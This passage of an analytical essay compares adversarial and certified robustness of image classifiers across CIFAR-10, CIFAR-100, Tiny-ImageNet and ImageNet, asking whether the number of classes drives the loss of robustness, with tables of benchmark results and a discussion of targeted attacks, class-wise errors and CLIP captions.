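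## How far the pattern holds across datasets, architectures and kinds of attack

Public benchmarks cover nearly two hundred adversarially trained networks, many more than the controlled experiments on the number of classes, K. Robustness scores on these benchmarks fall from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but rise from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet. If K were the main influence on robustness, they should fall at both steps.

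### The best scores under attack

RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy under untargeted l-infinity attacks. The table shows the top network for each dataset, from the results Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
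| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 76% |

These scores are not very recent. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Bunzel ranks three MeanSparse networks highest, with AutoAttack scores of 75.28%, 44.78% and 62.12%. The same networks score 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92% in Croce and colleagues' tables, probably because RobustBench reports the lowest accuracy any attack has reached.

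The ImageNet score isn't evidence that a thousand classes are safer than a hundred, because the attacker's perturbations can be only half as large as on CIFAR-100. RobustBench has no ImageNet ranking at the CIFAR-100 limit of 8/255. ImageNet also has about 1,280 training images per class, against 500 for CIFAR-100, and its photographs keep details that are lost at CIFAR-100's 32 × 32 resolution.

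The step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is a fairer test because the perturbation budget, the image size and the total number of original images stay the same. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. After subtracting these figures from the clean and robust scores, robust accuracy is 76% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, so chance explains about two points of the original 22-point gap.

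Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap either. One CIFAR-100 classifier on the leaderboard combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one, and has 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% robust accuracy. A much smaller CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, has almost the same clean accuracy (85.7%) but 52.5% robust accuracy. Combining networks this way probably reduces robustness somewhat, but even the top CIFAR-100 network has only 42.7% robust accuracy.

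Robust networks also lose the most clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Why ImageNet scores higher than Tiny-ImageNet

Certified results are easier to compare, because researchers report all four common datasets at the same l2 budget, 36/255 or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues set the early standard in 2023 with LiResNet. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, whose main layers preserve distances, and LipNeXt followed in 2026. The table gives certified accuracy, followed in brackets by that figure as a share of clean accuracy.

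| Dataset | Classes (K) | LiResNet (2023) | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.1% (85%) | 70.6% (87%) | 73.2% (86%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 41.5% (75%) | 40.2% (74%) | 44.1% (77%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 33.6% (72%) | 29.0% (70%) | 35.0% (77%) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 35.0% (77%) | 37.6% (76%) | 41.2% (72%) |

LiResNet's first three scores come from training that included artificial images, while the other scores in the table come from training without them. All three networks do better on ImageNet than on Tiny-ImageNet, though ImageNet has five times as many classes.

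The main reason is probably image size. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, the l2 norm of an image is about 28 for CIFAR, 55 for Tiny-ImageNet and 194 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. A budget of 0.14 is therefore 0.5% of the norm on CIFAR, 0.25% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.07% on ImageNet. The networks also don't make full use of the extra pixels. LiResNet's first layer turns every image into a 16 × 16 grid, whatever its size.

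Scaling the budget can correct for this. Enlarging a CIFAR image to 64 × 64 by repeating pixels doubles all l2 distances, and enlarging it to 224 × 224 multiplies them by seven. So a budget of 36/255 on CIFAR corresponds to 72/255 on Tiny-ImageNet and 252/255, or nearly 1, on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report results for LipNeXt at each of these budgets.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Scaled budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share |
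|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 72/255 | 45.5% | 25.9% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

With scaled budgets, certified accuracy falls every time K rises. ImageNet is only 3.5 points below Tiny-ImageNet, but the comparison favors ImageNet because its network has about eight times as many parameters and more than twice as many training images per class, and Hu and colleagues trained it specifically for a budget of 1. BRONet's two networks are closer in size, and the gap in certified accuracy between them is larger. A budget of 108/255 on ImageNet corresponds to 31/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. BRONet certifies 19.6% of ImageNet images at 108/255, and 29.0% of Tiny-ImageNet images at 36/255, which is slightly harder than the corresponding budget.

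But scaling may exaggerate how easy ImageNet classifiers are to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks need a smaller change per pixel when the same pictures are larger, so some of the fall in the second table may come from image size rather than K.

In LipNeXt, the largest CIFAR networks trained with artificial images fit the pattern at a perturbation budget of 72/255, where they certify 74% of their correct labels with ten classes and 62% with a hundred. At 36/255 the shares are 88% and 87%, which seems to contradict the pattern, since it would mean that K hardly matters once the label is right. I would not put much weight on the 87%, which is a little odd because the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy falls by 8.4 points over the first 36/255 of budget and by 16.0 over the next 36/255.

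### The gap across architectures

The gap between ten and a hundred classes appears in every kind of network that researchers have tested on both CIFAR datasets. In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained several certified networks with 12 blocks and 256 channels. Ordinary transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant because of attention, the step that lets each part of an image draw on the others. Hu and colleagues replaced that step with a fixed mixing rule in one version and a bounded form of attention in another.

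| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 59.2% (82%) | 35.0% (69%) | 24.2 |
| Conventional residual | 60.0% (81%) | 33.5% (70%) | 26.5 |
| LiResNet | 66.3% (82%) | 37.8% (70%) | 28.5 |
| Transformer, fixed mixing | 63.3% | 36.5% | 26.8 |
| Transformer, bounded attention | 56.6% | 28.4% | 28.2 |

The shares in brackets, available for the first three rows, are almost identical. Lai and colleagues found something similar when they put seven kinds of layer into the same overall design. For all seven, certified accuracy was 28.8 to 29.3 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But they used four million artificial images for CIFAR-10 and one million for CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 had only a fortieth as many per class.

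The gap also appears in adversarially trained networks. The next table uses results from Croce and colleagues, again with the perturbation budget halved on ImageNet. It includes small (S12) and large (L12) versions of XCiT, a transformer.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.7% (68%) | 28.5% (50%) | 25.3% (48%) |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 70.7% (76%) | 42.7% (57%) | |
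| XCiT-S12 | 56.1% (62%) | 32.2% (48%) | 41.8% (58%) |
| XCiT-L12 | 57.6% (63%) | 35.1% (50%) | 47.6% (65%) |

The two residual networks drop 28 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and the transformers drop 22 to 24. Different groups trained these models with different recipes, so the transformers' smaller drop may not be due to their design.

Network size seems to matter more on tasks with more classes. The large XCiT beats the small one by 1.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on ImageNet. The small ResNet-18 does worst on ImageNet even with the halved budget, although a different group trained that version. These results fit the idea that a network of fixed size has too little capacity as K grows. But Hu and colleagues' 2023 networks don't show the same trend, since widening LiResNet from 64 to 512 channels added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and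 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### When the wrong label is another breed of dog

All of the leaderboard attacks above are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. ImageNet's thousand classes include about 120 dog breeds, and an attack can succeed by making the classifier mistake one terrier breed for another, which many people would do without any attack.

Some early ImageNet evaluations used targeted attacks to avoid counting minor mistakes, such as confusing two dog breeds, as successes. The target was either a random label or the one the classifier scored lowest, so a success usually meant a serious mistake. For a picture of a dog, a random target is another breed only about 12% of the time.

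The choice between untargeted attacks and random targets also changes how K affects the measurement. In the earlier example, each rival's boundary has an independent 1% chance of lying within the budget. An untargeted attack then succeeds far more often with a hundred classes than with ten, but an attack on one random target succeeds 1% of the time, whatever K is. A comparison of datasets could therefore show that K has no effect on robustness under random targets and a very large effect under untargeted attacks, even though the boundaries are the same.

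Targeted and untargeted measurements are both valid, but for different purposes. A targeted score is appropriate when the attacker wants a specific label, such as making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. When any mistake is harmful, that score greatly overstates the classifier's robustness, as Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet measurements showed.

Another option is to keep the untargeted attack but count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same broad group as the true class. This amounts to merging labels, which never reduces the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error. How much it helps depends on which classes the errors fall into. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* reports counts that allow a rough calculation for a ten-class network trained with TRADES and tested on a thousand cat images.

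| Labels that count as correct | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 71.0% | 26.2% |
| Cat or dog | 79.8% | 51.6% |
| Any animal | 95.8% | 90.3% |

Forgiving a single rival, dog, nearly doubles the accuracy under attack. If any animal will do, the attack appears to do little harm.

The last figure overstates robustness, because the attack was designed only to move pictures away from the label "cat". Once a picture was classified as a dog, nothing in the attack specifically pushed it towards "truck". A fair test would target the four vehicle labels directly. The difference can be large. Yu and colleagues' attack, which took merged labels into account, halved one network's measured robust accuracy.

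The same problem would be worse on ImageNet. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, and for a photo of a dog, all nine could be other breeds. An evaluator who ran AutoAttack and then didn't count confusions between breeds as errors might never have tested whether a perturbation could make the classifier label the photo a cat.

Some successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet produce predictions that are hardly mistakes. Hu and colleagues point out that many of its photographs show several objects but have only one label, and that some labels are wrong. They suggest other measures, such as robust top-k accuracy, which requires only that the correct label stay among the k highest-scoring labels.

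### A few neighbours cause most of the errors

Under attack, the network also mistook the cat pictures for some classes much more often than others. Of the 738 it got wrong, it labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer. Those three labels account for 69% of the errors, and the four vehicle classes together for 13%. The same paper reports that errors cluster in a similar way on all six datasets it covers. On SVHN, 6 and 8 are often mistaken for each other. On STL-10, whose ten classes are much like CIFAR-10's, dogs are almost never mistaken for trucks.

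One experiment in the paper comes close to testing the effect of a single rival class. The researchers took 200 cat pictures that an attack had caused the network to label as dogs, removed every dog from the training set, and retrained the network on the remaining nine classes. When attacked again, 119 of the 200 pictures kept the label "cat", and the other 81 were given some other label.

This result supports the boundary-counting argument, since removing a rival class made most of the affected pictures robust. It also shows why counting rival classes alone is misleading. Few cat pictures had been misclassified as trucks, so removing the truck class could have directly helped only those few. The experiment did not control for retraining, however, and a second network with all ten classes might also have classified some of the 200 pictures correctly by chance.

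Training also involves a trade-off in robustness between neighbouring classes. When the researchers reduced the weight on robustness for dogs from 6 to 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. The boundary between the two classes had apparently moved towards the dogs.

Which classes are neighbours depends partly on features that have little to do with the class. When researchers gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, the network under attack confused digits whose backgrounds matched. In CIFAR-10, replacing the backgrounds of the cat pictures with white raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, with no change to the network or the number of classes.

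These patterns appear in more than one architecture. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, compared six robust CIFAR-10 models, including residual networks and DINOv2, a large vision transformer. For each class, they calculated the share of all misclassified images that the model gave that label. "Cat" had one of the highest shares across the models, while bird, deer and dog had low shares even though the models often misclassified pictures of those animals.

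A class whose pictures are easy to misclassify isn't necessarily an easy target for attacks on other classes' pictures. Under PGD, the models were least accurate on deer pictures, but they labelled a significant share of the other classes' pictures "cat". Medi and colleagues also found that targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 2/255, succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". They explain this by saying that cat pictures vary so much that the cat region has a complicated shape and borders most other classes' regions. If that's right, adding one varied class could make every other class easier to fool, while adding a narrow one might affect only the classes most like it.

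### Adding labels without retraining

Nearly all of these comparisons mix the effect of having more classes with the effect of training on them. Image-text models make it possible to separate the two. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a caption. To use it as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption with the highest score. One can then add a class by writing another caption, without retraining the model or changing the other captions' scores.

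None of the experiments above lengthened a list of captions in this way, but the result for adding classes to a fixed classifier implies that the radius can't grow for any image that keeps its label. True robust accuracy can't rise either, unless one of the new captions is also correct for a test image.

How much robustness falls should depend on which captions one adds. CLIP represents the image and each caption as vectors of length 1, and the score is their dot product. Take the ideal case of an image whose vector equals that of its correct caption, t_y. Its straight-line distance to the boundary with a rival caption t_k is then

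$$\tfrac12\,\|t_y-t_k\|=\sqrt{\frac{1-t_y\cdot t_k}{2}}.$$

If every wrong caption has a dot product of 0.5 with the correct one, the nearest boundary is 0.50 away, whether there are ten wrong captions or a thousand. Adding one near-synonym with a dot product of 0.9 cuts the distance to 0.22. These are distances between CLIP's vectors, and the pixel change needed to cover them depends on how sensitive the image encoder is. But both lists of captions use the same encoder, so any fall in the radius would have to come from the new captions.

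Real images don't match their captions this well, so even unrelated captions might occasionally make the classifier easier to fool. An experimenter could measure this by adding hundreds of unrelated captions to one copy of the list and a few near-synonyms to another. The attack would need to try every caption on the list, because with a weaker attack the measured robust accuracy could rise as the list got longer, even though the true robust accuracy can't rise.
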